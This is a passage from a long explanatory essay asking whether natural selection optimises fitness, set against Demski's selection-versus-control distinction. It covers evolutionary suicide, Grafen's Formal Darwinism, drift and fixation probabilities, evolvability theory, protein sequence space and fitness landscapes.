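Each of these patterns is incompatible with a score. If B can invade A, C can invade B and A can invade C, then B would need a higher score than A, C a higher score than B, and A a higher score than C, which is impossible. One such cycle shows that a model has no optimisation principle. Gyllenberg and colleagues also report a partial converse for asexual organisms. If fitness varies smoothly enough with the traits, a model with none of these patterns and no borderline cases in which two types tie must have an optimisation principle.

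Birch cites research that found these circles in lizards and in bacteria, where three types replace one another in turn. Each replacement is ordinary natural selection, but over many generations the population isn't climbing any fixed ranking, so it isn't optimising in Yudkowsky's sense or in Demski's.

By contrast, the cooperators and defectors do have an optimisation principle. If each type's score is its fitness without the shared benefit, 1 for cooperators and 2 for defectors, then selection reliably moves the population to the higher score, and this lowers mean fitness. *Adaptive Dynamics and Evolving Biodiversity* makes the general point that many evolving systems have no optimisation principle, and that even when evolution does optimise, it need not maximise a population's viability.

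It is harder to say how often real populations meet the condition. Rohr and Loeuille (2022) accept that the theorem is fully general but find it unclear how its mathematical requirements translate into biology. In their 1996 paper, Metz and colleagues similarly concede that they could easily invent mechanisms that satisfy their condition but had not been able to characterise the whole class of such mechanisms.

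### Evolving to extinction

Selection can cause a viable population to adapt in a way that makes it die out, a process called evolutionary suicide. Gyllenberg and Parvinen (2001) study this process in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for evolutionary suicide*.

Vitale and Kisdi (2018) explain how this can happen. The size a population settles at depends on its members' traits, such as how much food they can collect and how much they expose themselves to predators. As those traits evolve, that size changes, and at some point there may no longer be a stable size.

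Suppose a species hunts in groups, so its population is stable at 1,000 animals but can't recover if it falls below 300. A greedier type then spreads because it does better than its neighbours, although it makes hunting less efficient for all of them. The stable size drops to 800 and then 600, while the minimum size for recovery rises to 400 and then 450. Once the two sizes meet, at say 500, births no longer balance deaths at any size, and the population collapses from about 500 to zero. Mathematicians call this kind of meeting point a catastrophic bifurcation.

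Gyllenberg and Parvinen note that evolutionary suicide requires a discontinuous transition to extinction, and Gyllenberg adds in a short account of the subject that the population dies out from a relatively high density. A rough explanation is that members of a very sparse population hardly affect one another, so a type that does better than its neighbours usually does so by surviving or breeding more successfully, which also helps the population recover. In a dense population, a type can do better at its neighbours' expense right up to the point where the population collapses.

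These results come from models and show what natural selection can do, but not how often it happens. That is enough to refute the claim that natural selection, on its own, always improves a population's prospects.

### Which fitness, and when?

Behavioural ecologists often assume that selection maximises fitness, while most population geneticists doubt it. Birch argues that the two groups often have different claims in mind. A claim can be about the mean fitness of a population or the fitness of each individual in it, and it can describe either the population's equilibrium or its direction of change. Each of the four resulting claims has a counterexample among the cases above.

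| | Where the population comes to rest | While it is changing |
|---|---|---|
| Mean fitness | The mean is at a maximum. Moran's model is a counterexample. | Selection pushes the mean upwards. The cooperators are a counterexample. |
| Individual fitness | Every organism has the fittest available traits. The sickle-cell case is a counterexample. | Selection pushes organisms towards the fittest available traits. Rock-paper-scissors is a counterexample. |

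The claims about individuals hold in some cases where the claims about means fail. When every member of the population is a defector, mean fitness is at its lowest possible value, but each defector has a fitness of 2 and would have only 1 as a cooperator. Each is doing the best it can given what the others do, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. An ecologist's description of an animal as maximising its fitness is often best understood in this sense.

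The sickle-cell case is still a problem, because most people in it don't have the fittest available traits. The theoretical biologist Peter Hammerstein answers this with what he calls the streetcar theory. A population is like a tram that makes several temporary stops before its final one, and the temporary stops depend on the details of the population's genetics. A new mutation might one day give people resistance to malaria without the risk of anaemia, and the population would then move on from its present stop. Hammerstein argues that the last stop will be a Nash equilibrium. As Birch observes, a population will get there only if suitable mutations occur and the environment stays the same for long enough, and there is no theoretical guarantee of either.

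### Grafen's links

The biologist Alan Grafen made the most ambitious attempt to justify the ecologists' way of speaking. His project, Formal Darwinism, connects population genetics with the mathematics that economists use for rational choice. He takes a set of available traits and a quantity to maximise, then proves four links between that optimisation problem and the Price equation:

1. If every organism already has the best available traits, there are no fitness differences for selection to act on, and no available trait would spread if it appeared.
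2. If all of them fall equally short of the best, there are still no differences to act on, but a better trait would spread if it appeared.
3. If they differ in fitness, the frequency of each gene changes by its covariance with relative fitness.
4. If there are no differences and no available trait would spread, every organism has the best available traits.

The proofs assume that there is no mutation, that each parent's genes have an equal chance of being passed on, and that all individuals face the same environment. The first version of the project (2002) also excluded social interactions and frequency dependence. Grafen dealt with social interactions in 2006 by replacing an organism's own reproduction with inclusive fitness, which also includes its effects on its relatives' reproduction. According to Birch, the work on frequency dependence remains largely unfinished. Gardner and Welch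 propose treating the present mix of types as part of the environment that all individuals share. The optimum can then change from one generation to the next.

Birch accepts the proofs but denies that they show what Grafen wants them to. The links describe a population with no fitness differences and no better trait available, which isn't the same as a stable equilibrium. The imaginary population in which everyone has one sickle-cell allele meets both conditions but lasts only one generation. The real equilibrium, with the allele at a low frequency, is stable even though people differ in fitness. Links 2 and 3 don't establish the direction of change either, because they also hold when three types replace one another in a cycle.

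Grafen himself has drawn attention to the sickle-cell cases, as Birch acknowledges. But Grafen wrote in 2014 that we should expect something close to fitness maximisation except in particular kinds of circumstances, and Birch replies that the links don't show whether the favourable cases are common or rare. Birch has the better argument, because a theorem that is equally true of both kinds of case can't be evidence that either kind is more common.

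### Is it optimisation at all?

The philosopher Samir Okasha takes a middle position. According to the abstract of his chapter *Wright's Adaptive Landscape, Fisher's Fundamental Theorem*, populations climb hills in the adaptive landscape only under particular conditions, and even then don't usually take the steepest route, so likening natural selection to goal-directed choice is misleading. Fisher's theorem supports only a weak sense in which selection optimises, because it requires a very specific understanding of a constant environment.

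The remark about the steepest route seems to contradict Otwinowski and LaMont's finding that selection follows that route exactly, largely because the two measure distance differently. In the simple asexual model, selection takes the steepest path if a given change in frequency counts for more in a rare type than in a common one. If all changes in frequency count equally, selection generally takes some other path. Neither result covers cases where fitness depends on frequency.

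Okasha and Birch also differ over the "constant environment". In 2008 Okasha suggested that Fisher's partial change is the effect that selection has when the environment stays constant. A gene's environment must then include all the other genes it might occur with. Birch objects that when genes interact, selection can't act without changing this environment, because it acts by changing how common genes are. The modified claim then amounts to saying that selection raises mean fitness whenever nothing prevents it. The two agree on the mathematics and, more or less, that Fisher's theorem doesn't give selection a built-in tendency to produce adaptation, but they disagree about how much meaning the partial change still has.

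A stronger view is that natural selection can't be interpreted as optimising fitness, or anything that rises and falls with mean fitness, even when fitness doesn't depend on frequency. Moran's model supports this well as a general claim about sexual populations. But it isn't always true, because in the population with fitnesses of 1.0 and 1.1, mean fitness rises every generation until the fitter type has taken over. The view also doesn't rule out other objective functions, and Metz and colleagues have shown exactly when one exists.

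### Optimality models without the big claim

Selection often fails to maximise fitness, yet biologists get good results by assuming that it does. To build an optimality model, a biologist lists the traits an animal could have, estimates how each would affect its fitness in the present environment, and predicts that the one that gives the highest fitness will be common.

Gyllenberg and colleagues attribute this success to the biologist having measured the environment. At an evolutionary resting point that no mutant can invade, the resident type has the highest fitness in the environment it has created. A biologist who measures that environment can therefore predict the trait by looking for the maximum, but hasn't predicted the environment, which evolution also produced. The method becomes unreliable when people change the conditions, for instance by introducing a new fishing regime, because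 the environment will then change along with the fish.

Potochnik (2008), in *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World*, defends the models differently, by distinguishing stronger and weaker uses of them. In what she calls the strong use, the biologist claims that selection is the only important influence on a trait, so the trait should closely match the predicted optimum. In the weak use, the biologist claims only that the model correctly represents selection's part in producing the trait. The model can still be correct if drift, inherited constraints or lack of time kept the trait away from the optimum. In an even weaker use, biologists use the model to explore whether selection *could* have had such an effect.

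The best-known attack on optimality thinking, by Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin in 1979, is aimed at the strong use. Potochnik argues that biologists seldom intend this use. She points out that they put most of their effort into checking the estimated fitnesses, the range of possible traits and whether the trait is heritable, and much less into finding out whether the animals have reached the optimum.

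John Maynard Smith, who brought game theory into evolutionary biology, also defended optimality models. Potochnik cites him for the point that such models must take account of existing constraints. Even on the weak use, a model showing that kangaroos would do better by running would be of little interest if every form between hopping and running moved badly.

This is consistent with Moran and Metz, who deny that there is a general law by which selection maximises fitness, because Potochnik's weak use doesn't need such a law. Moran and Metz do disagree with people who infer the law from the success of some optimality models. Birch recommends reversing this inference. Some traits come close to maximising fitness, and this requires special conditions, so each such trait is a clue that those conditions held in its past. One can then look for independent evidence about, for example, how the population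 mated or how long its environment stayed the same.

A good match between a trait and its predicted optimum also doesn't show how the trait evolved. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober proposed in 1994 that selection is a sufficient explanation of a trait if adding other factors, such as drift and mutation, to an optimality model would not significantly improve its predictions. Novick, in *One Kind of Adaptationism*, objects that this test gives priority to outcomes over processes. The same trait could have spread directly through one large population, or it could have become available only after a small group passed by chance through a period of lower fitness. An optimality model makes the same prediction in both cases, so its success can't show whether the process was selection or control, in Demski's sense.

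## How good is the feedback that natural selection receives?

To find out whether natural selection is selection or control in Demski's sense, we have to look at how it works, beginning with its feedback. Commenter A called this "far from perfect", while commenter B accepted that it was direct. The word "imperfect" runs together three different defects:

- Feedback can be noisy. The number of cubs a wolf raises depends partly on luck.
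- Feedback can be hard to attribute. That one number scores the wolf's whole genome, so it doesn't show which genes helped.
- Feedback can be late. The number isn't complete until the wolf has finished breeding, and some effects of its genes appear only in later generations.

### Noise

In a population of constant size, each copy of a gene leaves one copy in the next generation on average. If the number follows a Poisson distribution, a copy has a 36.8 per cent chance of leaving none. A mutation that raises the expected number by 1 per cent lowers this chance only to 36.4 per cent, so whether it survives its first generation is almost entirely luck.

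According to Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, Ronald Fisher first put numbers on this role of chance in 1922. A mutation "fixes" when it spreads to every member of the population. For a new mutation in a species with two copies of each gene, The Biology Project gives the probability of fixation as

u = (1 − e⁻²ˢ)/(1 − e⁻⁴ᴺˢ),

where s is the advantage that the mutation gives and N is the number of breeding individuals. Here N also stands for the effective population size, the size of an idealised population in which genetic drift would be equally strong. A neutral mutation, with no effect on fitness, fixes with probability 1/(2N), because each of the 2N copies of the gene is equally likely to be the one whose descendants take over.

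The formula gives these results for N = 10,000:

| Effect on fitness (s) | Probability of fixing | Compared with a neutral mutation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0198 | 396 times as likely |
| 0.00001 | 0.0000607 | 1.21 times as likely |
| 0 | 0.00005 | the same |
| −0.00001 | 0.0000407 | 0.81 times as likely |
| −0.01 | practically zero | practically never |

A mutation with a 1 per cent advantage disappears about 98 times out of 100. (Otwinowski and LaMont give 99 per cent for the Moran model, in which individuals die and are replaced one at a time.) An engineer would be unhappy with a search program that discarded improvements this often. The opposite error is much rarer, as a mutation with a 1 per cent disadvantage almost never takes over. A useful mutation that disappears can also arise again, and after 35 separate occurrences the chance that at least one has taken over is about even.

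The noise also matters less as a mutation spreads, because more individuals carry it. *Fixation of new alleles* gives Kimura's formula for any starting frequency p, which has 4Nsp in place of 2s in the numerator. Once the mutation with the 1 per cent advantage has reached 200 of the 20,000 copies, its chance of fixing is 98 per cent.

For the advantage of 0.00001, luck dominates throughout. The balance between selection and luck depends on the product 4Ns, which is 400 for the larger advantage and 0.4 for the smaller one. In a population of 10 million, the smaller advantage would also give 400, and the mutation would fix 400 times as often as a neutral one, but still only about once in 50,000 times.

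### The drift barrier

The evolutionary geneticist Michael Lynch used this limit to explain why organisms make as many errors as they do when they copy their DNA. New mutations do more harm than good on average, so genes that make copying more accurate should spread. But as copying improves, fewer errors are left to prevent, and eventually the advantage of a further improvement is too small for selection to overcome drift. Lynch called this limit the drift barrier.

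The theory predicts lower mutation rates in species with larger effective populations. *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* reports that rates per DNA letter per generation are 100 to 1,000 times lower in single-celled organisms such as yeast, which have much larger effective populations, than in vertebrates. *Evolution of the Insertion-Deletion Mutation Rate Across the Tree of Life* (Sung, Ackerman and colleagues, 2016) found the same inverse relationship for mutations that insert or delete DNA, using direct estimates from 14 species. The pattern is less clear within mammals, partly because their effective population sizes differ less.

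The theory explains the actual rates less well. *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* estimates the barrier for several species and finds that all of them mutate much faster. The mutation rate is more than 100 times the barrier in fruit flies and more than 3,000 times the barrier in baker's yeast. If accuracy were all that mattered, selection should be able to push yeast's rate much lower, but *Population size interacts with reproductive longevity to shape the germline mutation rate* notes that accurate copying also has drawbacks, including the energy it uses.

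*Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum* still describes the drift barrier as the best available explanation of the differences between species. It also reports that laboratory populations evolved lower mutation rates even after losing one of their DNA repair systems, so physical limits on accuracy probably don't keep rates up. The drift barrier seems to explain part of the pattern across species without determining each species' rate. The more general claim, that selection can't reliably sort variants with tiny effects in small populations, follows from Kimura's formula whatever sets the mutation rate.

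### Attribution

Suppose a yeast cell carries a mutation that lowers its fitness by 1 per cent, then acquires another that raises it by 5 per cent. If the cell reproduces asexually, its descendants inherit both, and the pair spreads with a net advantage of about 4 per cent. Biologists say that the harmful mutation "hitchhikes" on the helpful one.

Poor attribution can also waste good mutations. If two cells in an asexual population each acquire a different helpful mutation, their descendants compete, and one mutation may drive out the other even though a cell with both would do best. This is called clonal interference. *Phenotypic and molecular evolution across 10,000 generations in laboratory budding yeast populations* sequenced 90 populations and often found groups of mutations that became very common, then vanished when another group outcompeted them.

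Sex improves this feedback because recombination puts the same mutation into many different genomes. The good and bad effects of the other genes then tend to average out, so the mutation's own effect has more influence on whether it spreads.

One experiment with baker's yeast measured the difference this makes. The experimenters kept twelve populations asexual and made six others mate every 90 generations, for about 1,000 generations. The sexual populations adapted significantly faster. In the asexual ones, a mutation that had become common enough to detect was about equally likely to fix whether or not it altered a protein. Fewer mutations fixed in the sexual populations, and the great majority of those altered a protein, which suggests that selection was sorting mutations better.

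The experimenters crossed evolved cells with their ancestor to measure the effects of individual mutations. This scattered the mutations among many genomes, so the experimenters could follow each one's frequency for 70 generations and estimate its average effect. Every group of mutations that had taken over an asexual population included at least one helpful mutation, but harmful ones had fixed as well. The experimenters identified no harmful mutation that had fixed in a sexual population. The closest to an exception was a mutation in the gene MET2, which reduced fitness in the ancestor but increased it in the evolved genome. Because its effect depended on the rest of the genome, even perfect attribution could not give it a single score.

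Gray and Goddard (2012), in *Sex enhances adaptation by unlinking beneficial from detrimental mutations*, also concluded from yeast populations that sex separates good mutations from bad ones. How much harm hitchhiking does without sex is less certain. *Spontaneous single-nucleotide substitutions and microsatellite mutations have distinct distributions of fitness effects* describes another study of asexual yeast, in which only about 3 per cent of hitchhiking mutations were clearly harmful and only one of the 116 tested reduced fitness by more than 1 per cent. It suggests that many of the apparently neutral mutations are slightly harmful and that their effects add up. That would reconcile the two results, but it relies on effects too small for the usual tests to measure individually.

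### Delay

A wolf's final cub count comes too late to help that wolf, but its cubs are already part of the next generation. Delay therefore matters less for a population than for a missile that flies only once, as long as conditions stay much the same.

The environment may have to stay the same for a long time. In a population of 10,000, a mutation with a 1 per cent advantage needs about 2,000 generations to spread from one copy to nearly all of them, if it isn't lost first. Frozen Evolution's *Effective size of the population* cites Kimura's result that a neutral mutation that fixes takes 4N generations on average, which is 40,000 here. If the environment changes before a beneficial mutation has finished spreading, the population may still be filling up with variants that suited the old environment.

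A different problem arises when a gene's effects appear in later generations. A mutator, for example, is a gene variant that raises the mutation rate, so the harm it causes accumulates over time. *The Evolutionary Interplay of Somatic and Germline Mutation Rates* explains that selection against mutators is weak in sexual species because most of the harmful mutations they cause are on other chromosomes, and recombination soon separates these mutations from the mutator. Lynch estimated that a mutator's disadvantage is only about as large as the harm from the new mutations it causes in a single generation. Recombination therefore makes a gene's delayed effects harder to attribute to it, even though it makes immediate effects easier to attribute.

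In an asexual population, the mutator stays linked to the mutations it causes, so it can spread along with any helpful ones. Raynes, Gazzara and Sniegowski (2011) tested this in *Mutator dynamics in sexual and asexual experimental populations of yeast* by mixing mutator strains with normal yeast. The mutators became more common in every asexual population with two sets of chromosomes, and nearly took over some of them within 150 generations. They declined in the corresponding sexual populations, as the theory predicts. But this mutator also immediately reduced fitness by enough to explain the decline on its own, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of recombination.

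### What a population can learn from scores alone

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant built a mathematical model in 2009 to find out what evolution can achieve with this kind of feedback. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) reviews the model, which represents an organism as a rule r that gives one of two responses, +1 or −1, to each situation x. An ideal rule f always gives the best response. The organism's performance is the average of r(x)f(x) over the situations it meets.

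If an organism responds correctly in three of four equally common situations, its performance is (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4, or 0.5. The score would be the same whichever response was wrong, so the attribution problem is built into the model. Mutation produces altered rules, and selection acts on their estimated performance. Valiant calls a class of ideal rules evolvable if some mutation scheme reliably gets close to any rule in the class without an impractical number of generations or organisms.

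In 2008 Vitaly Feldman, working from an earlier version of the model, proved that evolution in this sense is exactly as powerful as a limited form of machine learning. The learner can only choose a function φ and ask for the average of φ(x)f(x), which it receives with some error. It never sees individual situations with their correct responses. Computer scientists call these questions correlational statistical queries. *Robust Learning under Strong Noise via SQs* (2020) states Feldman's result in both directions, that whatever a learner can learn from such queries can evolve, and vice versa. Proving that such a learner can learn whatever can evolve is the easier half, because a learner that can ask for the score of any rule can imitate mutation and selection. To prove the other half, Feldman constructed an evolutionary process that simulates the learner's queries.

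*Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010) extends the equivalence to cases where the ideal rule gradually changes, and to cases where performance must not drop much along the way. In *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability* (2010), Feldman described a large new class of evolutionary algorithms whose performance keeps improving, and concluded that evolvability is more versatile than earlier results had suggested.

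Even without noise, such scores can't guide selection to the solution of some problems. Suppose an organism senses 20 signals, each on or off, and every combination is equally common. The best response is +1 if an even number of signals in a certain subset are on, and −1 otherwise. A rule of the same type that uses any other subset will be right exactly half the time, so it scores 0 even if its subset differs from the right one by a single signal. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, subsets, and all but one of them score 0. Selection therefore can't favour organisms whose subsets are closer to the right one.

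Feldman's theorem therefore shows what is possible with this kind of feedback, but not that living things reach the limit. The mutations in his construction are designed to carry out the learner's queries, and there is no reason to expect DNA to mutate that way.

### How much information gets through

Population genetics offers a more direct way to measure what selection achieves with its feedback. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, compare two sets of probabilities for how a population will turn out, one with selection and one with mutation and drift alone. The information D is the difference between them in bits. If ψ(u) is the probability of outcome u with selection and φ(u) is its probability without,

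D = Σ ψ(u) log₂[ψ(u)/φ(u)].

If selection fixes particular letters at n positions in the DNA and leaves the rest to chance, D is 2n bits. Yudkowsky's formula gives the same answer, since a random sequence has one chance in 4ⁿ of matching at all n positions. His formula lacked an obvious baseline for organisms. This definition uses what would have happened to the same population without selection.

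Hledík and colleagues prove that the information can't grow by more than kNC per generation on average. Here k is 1 for asexual populations and 2 for sexual ones in which selection acts on both parents, and C measures how much fitness varies:

C = Σ xw log₂w,

where x is a type's frequency and w is its fitness divided by the population's mean. In the earlier example of a population split equally between fitnesses of 1.0 and 1.1, C is about 0.0016. With 10,000 asexual individuals, the limit is then about 16 bits in the first generation.

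The actual gain is much smaller, only one bit, because the fitter type is almost certain to take over but would have done so half the time by luck alone. Most of the variation in fitness only made the fitter type win sooner. This is why Hledík and colleagues find that weak selection is the most efficient. A population can gain up to N bits per unit of C when selection is very weak, but only one bit per unit when selection is strong enough to guarantee that a new mutation fixes.

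This makes the tiny advantage of 0.00001, which seemed almost useless, more important. In a population of 10,000, a mutation with that advantage fixes about 1.5 times as often as one with an equal disadvantage. If mutations in the two directions are equally common, a site in the DNA will have the better letter about 60 per cent of the time. A thousand independent sites like this would have about 600 better letters, whereas drift alone would give about 500, and seldom fewer than 470 or more than 530. Selection therefore has a large and reliable effect on a trait that depends on all of these sites, even though luck largely decides what happens at each one.

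Hledík and colleagues simulated a similar case, with 40 individuals and 1,000 genes, each with a better and a worse version. Selection maintained only about 0.09 bits of information per gene, but 88 bits in the trait as a whole. Without recombination, the same kind of population maintained less information for the same variation in fitness.

They also describe selection as exerting "control" on evolution and call its cost a "cost of control". They took this language from control theory, where the cost measures how far each step pushes a random process away from its usual course. The calculation involves no set point and doesn't require a single path, so it could also apply to simulated annealing. Using it doesn't make natural selection a control process in Demski's sense.

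Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, warn against inferring the amount of information from the strength of selection in a finished genome. In their model, the effect of every DNA letter depends on all the others. A genome of 5 million letters typically acquires only about 17 beneficial mutations before every possible single change is harmful. Every position is then under selection, so counting two bits per position would give 10 million bits, even though nearly all the letters are the random ones the genome started with. Peck and Waxman therefore propose a measure based on how much knowing about natural selection reduces our uncertainty about which organisms live in a given environment.

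### Can feedback quality decide the question?

In *Selection vs Control*, Demski drops feedback quality as a way to distinguish selection from control because of some examples. It looks like a natural dividing line because a program that can test options very easily can check them all and return the best. The examples are more informative if we consider the three defects in feedback separately.

Demski counts stochastic gradient descent, simulated annealing and game-tree search as selection, and each has feedback with a different weakness. Stochastic gradient descent has noisy feedback, so it shows that a selection process can tolerate noise. It doesn't show that one can tolerate poor attribution, because it calculates a separate slope for every weight in the network, which is far better attribution than natural selection has. Simulated annealing is a better example of poor attribution because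 it receives a single score for a complete setting of the weights. Demski's example of game-tree search illustrates delay. The full value of a chess move appears only at the end of the game, and calculating it exactly would take far too long, so the program looks some moves ahead and relies on approximate ratings of the positions it finds.

One could object that he is relying on his own sense of where these methods belong. His thermostat with a perfect thermometer is harder to dismiss, because it still doesn't try out alternatives and compare them. The quality of the feedback doesn't determine whether a process is a controller or a selector. Natural selection has all three defects, which makes it slow and wasteful, as A said, but this isn't evidence that it is a control process.

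The kind of feedback is more relevant than its quality. A controller uses its readings to work out which way to push, whereas the number of cubs a wolf has only scores an option that the population has already tried. Such a score is enough to meet Demski's criterion of direct feedback.

B was therefore right to answer yes, if the options are whole organisms. If they are individual mutations, as A seems to assume, the feedback is much less direct, because each mutation's score also depends on the rest of the genome and on luck. Sex sharpens the contrast, because it breaks up each genome after one noisy trial, while a successful mutation is then tested in thousands of different genomes.

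## How much of the space of possible organisms can natural selection reach?

Demski requires a selection process to be able to try any option in its search space. Commenter A replied that natural selection can't, because most of the space is unreachable. A genotype could be unreachable because it is several mutations away from anything now alive, because every route to it passes through organisms that couldn't survive, or because the route is too long for the time available. Demski's scheme already allows for distance and time, since a selection process may work by small changes and may run out of time before trying everything. A's objection is therefore strongest if many genotypes have no survivable route to them.

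### How many proteins has life tried?

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and living things ordinarily use 20 kinds. A chain of 100 amino acids can have 20¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁰, different sequences. Replacing a single amino acid in any one sequence can produce only 1,900 others, so almost all possible sequences are more than one replacement away from it.

Dryden, Thomson and White (2008), in *How much of protein sequence space has been explored by life on Earth?*, estimated how many sequences life has tried so far. For an upper limit, they took 10³⁰ bacteria with 10,000 genes each and assumed that every gene was unique and turned into a completely new one every year for four billion years. That gives 4 × 10⁴³ sequences, which is still only about three parts in 10⁸⁷ of the space. Their lower limit is 4 × 10²¹, based on a billion species with 1,000 sequences each. (They say that only one sequence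 per species changes each year, but this would give 4 × 10¹⁸. Their figure requires all 1,000 to change.)

They conclude, however, that life may well have explored all the sequences that matter. At most positions in a protein, it makes little difference which exact amino acid is present, and some theoretical models distinguish only between amino acids that attract water and those that repel it. With two kinds instead of 20, a chain of 100 has about 10³⁰ possible sequences, far below the upper limit but well above the lower one. If only 33 positions on the protein's surface matter, there are about 10¹⁰, fewer than either limit. Experiments support the general idea, because proteins made from a reduced set of amino acids can still fold and work.

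The upper limit treats each year's genes as fresh draws from the whole space, whereas real genes are slightly altered copies of earlier ones. Isakova, Streltsova and colleagues (2026), in *Descent from a common ancestor restricts exploration of protein sequence space*, compared related proteins in vertebrates and bacteria, then simulated protein evolution while varying the strictness of selection, the interactions between positions and the shape of the family tree. Starting from a single ancestral sequence restricted exploration far more than anything else they varied. Related proteins share many amino acids simply because those positions haven't changed since their common ancestor. Proteins have changed about once per position since the last common ancestor of all living things, but in the simulations the starting point stopped mattering only after about nine changes per position.

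Isakova and colleagues estimate that evolution in the bacterial group that includes *E. coli* has explored, on average, about 10⁻⁶⁴ of the working sequences in each protein family. For all bacteria and archaea, they estimate roughly 10⁻⁵⁶. These fractions are probably too small, because the model assumes that working sequences are as common far from proteins found in living organisms as they are nearby, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic. But even if the second estimate is too small by a factor of 10⁴⁰, the explored fraction is still only about 10⁻¹⁶.

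The two papers disagree partly because they count different things. If a million sequences do the same job, Dryden and colleagues consider it enough to have tried one of them, while Isakova and colleagues count the other 999,999 as unexplored. Nobody knows how many useful functions the untried sequences could perform. But an optimiser doesn't have to cover the whole space if it reaches the high-ranked part. Isakova and colleagues cite an experimental estimate that about one in 10¹¹ random chains of 80 amino acids can bind ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy. There are about 10¹⁰⁴ such chains, so roughly 10⁹³ of them would bind ATP, and life could have found many of these even if it missed nearly all of them.

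### The word game

In 1969 the biologist Frank Salisbury objected to natural selection on the grounds that the space of possible protein sequences is so large, and working proteins so rare within it, that mutation would practically never produce one. Selection would then have nothing to act on.

Maynard Smith answered him in *Natural selection and the concept of a protein space* (1970) with a word game, which he had already used in an essay called *The Limitations of Molecular Evolution* (1962). Like Arthur's puzzle of turning HEAD into TAIL, it allows one change of letter at a time and only real words. WORD becomes GENE in four steps:

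WORD, WORE, GORE, GONE, GENE.

The words stand for proteins and the letters for amino acids. Each word has to be real because a protein that doesn't work will usually disappear before a second mutation can repair it. If a protein needs two changes to improve, and either change alone would ruin it, evolution will rarely make the improvement.

Maynard Smith then worked out how common working proteins have to be. Let N be the number of proteins that are one mutation away from a working protein, and let f be the fraction of them that are at least as good as it is in some environment. If

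fN > 1,

each working protein leads on average to more than one other, so the working proteins can form a network. For a protein of 100 amino acids, he put N at about 1,000, because the genetic code doesn't allow every replacement in a single mutation. The fraction f therefore has to be more than one in 1,000.

This doesn't contradict Salisbury's claim that working proteins are extremely rare overall, because f describes only the neighbours of a protein that already works. Similarly, changing one letter of a real four-letter word is much more likely to give another word than typing four letters at random.

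The condition also doesn't guarantee that all working proteins are in the same network. Maynard Smith compared proteins to four-letter words, most of which connect, rather than to eight-letter words, which form small isolated groups. But he found an isolated pair even among four-letter words, ALSO and ALTO. He left open what fraction of useful proteins evolution can't reach, and Isakova and colleagues say that biologists have made little progress on this question since.

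His argument also isn't independent evidence that the network exists, because he assumed that proteins had evolved through selection and drift and inferred that the routes must be there. To check this, someone has to make the neighbours of a working protein and see how many work.

### Peaks, plateaus and valleys

Selection can block a series of mutations even if every organism along the way could survive, because it also removes variants slightly less fit than their rivals. Biologists therefore use a stricter standard than survival, the accessible path, on which every mutation increases fitness. A genotype fitter than all its one-mutation neighbours is called a peak, and no accessible path leads away from it.

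The earlier two-gene example has two peaks, AB with a fitness of 1.2 and ab with 1.1, while the mixtures have a fitness of 0.9. An asexual population of ab individuals would have to pass through one of the mixtures to reach AB. Each mutation is harmful alone but helpful when the other is already present, which geneticists call reciprocal sign epistasis.

If no mutations are neutral, a landscape needs this pattern to have more than one peak, according to the review *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026). But the pattern doesn't guarantee a second peak. In a landscape with many genes, nearly every pair of genes can show it and there can still be only one peak, because a mutation in a third gene may open another uphill path.

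Sewall Wright worried in 1932 that populations would get stuck on low peaks. There are several ways for them to get off:

- **Drift in a small population.** Harmful mutations occasionally spread by luck, which can carry the population down into a valley and let it climb the other side. Wright himself thought that drift and migration were needed.
- **A neutral network.** Many genotypes produce the same trait, and a population can move among them without losing fitness. The DNA triplets CTG and CTT both code for the amino acid leucine. One mutation turns CTT into TTT, which codes for phenylalanine, but no single mutation turns CTG into a triplet for phenylalanine. A silent change from CTG to CTT therefore makes a new amino acid available.
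- **A spare copy.** If a gene has been duplicated, one copy can pass through useless sequences while the other keeps the organism alive. Maynard Smith raised this possibility but didn't know how often it happened.
- **Two mutations at once.** A cell can acquire both changes in one division and skip the unfit intermediate.

Evolution is very slow when it requires two particular mutations to occur in the same cell division. In *E. coli*, any given DNA letter changes to a particular other letter about seven times in 10¹¹ divisions. In a population of 100 million, one particular mutation therefore occurs about every 140 generations, but a particular pair occurs in the same division only about once in two trillion generations. The wait is shorter if the first mutation is only slightly harmful on its own, because its carriers survive for a while and one of them may acquire the second.

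### A landscape measured almost completely

To find out how often populations get stuck, we need to know the fitness of every genotype in a region, including those that no living thing carries. Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023), in *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, measured the fitness of nearly every genotype in a small part of one *E. coli* gene. The gene codes for DHFR, an enzyme that the antibiotic trimethoprim blocks. They varied nine DNA letters, which code for three amino acids, in every possible way, giving 4⁹, or 262,144, variants. They then grew the bacteria together in trimethoprim and counted each variant before and after to measure the fitness of 99.7 per cent of them.

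Only 7 per cent of the variants had a working enzyme. But Papkou and colleagues' counts imply that about 18 of a typical working variant's 27 neighbours also work. That is good evidence for Maynard Smith's view that working proteins cluster, at least in this region. One reason is that the genetic code often assigns similar triplets to the same amino acid or to similar ones.

The main analysis covers a connected set of 135,178 variants, made up of working variants and their immediate neighbours. It contains 514 peaks, of which 408 are less fit than the normal *E. coli* sequence and only 74 are high. If populations stopped at peaks at random, about one in seven would reach a high one. In a million simulated climbs from random starting points, with one mutation spreading at a time, 76.5 per cent reached a high peak. When the researchers simulated 2,600 populations of competing mutants for 100,000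 generations, 73.1 per cent reached one, typically in about 5,000 generations.

The high peaks are easy to reach because accessible paths lead to them from many variants. A typical high peak can be reached from 69 per cent of the variants, and a typical low peak from only 28 variants in total. The proportion of shortest routes to a high peak that are accessible falls from 86 per cent when the peak is two mutations away to 21 per cent when it is five away and 1 per cent when it is nine away. But nine mutations can occur in 362,880 orders, so even 1 per cent can amount to thousands of routes.

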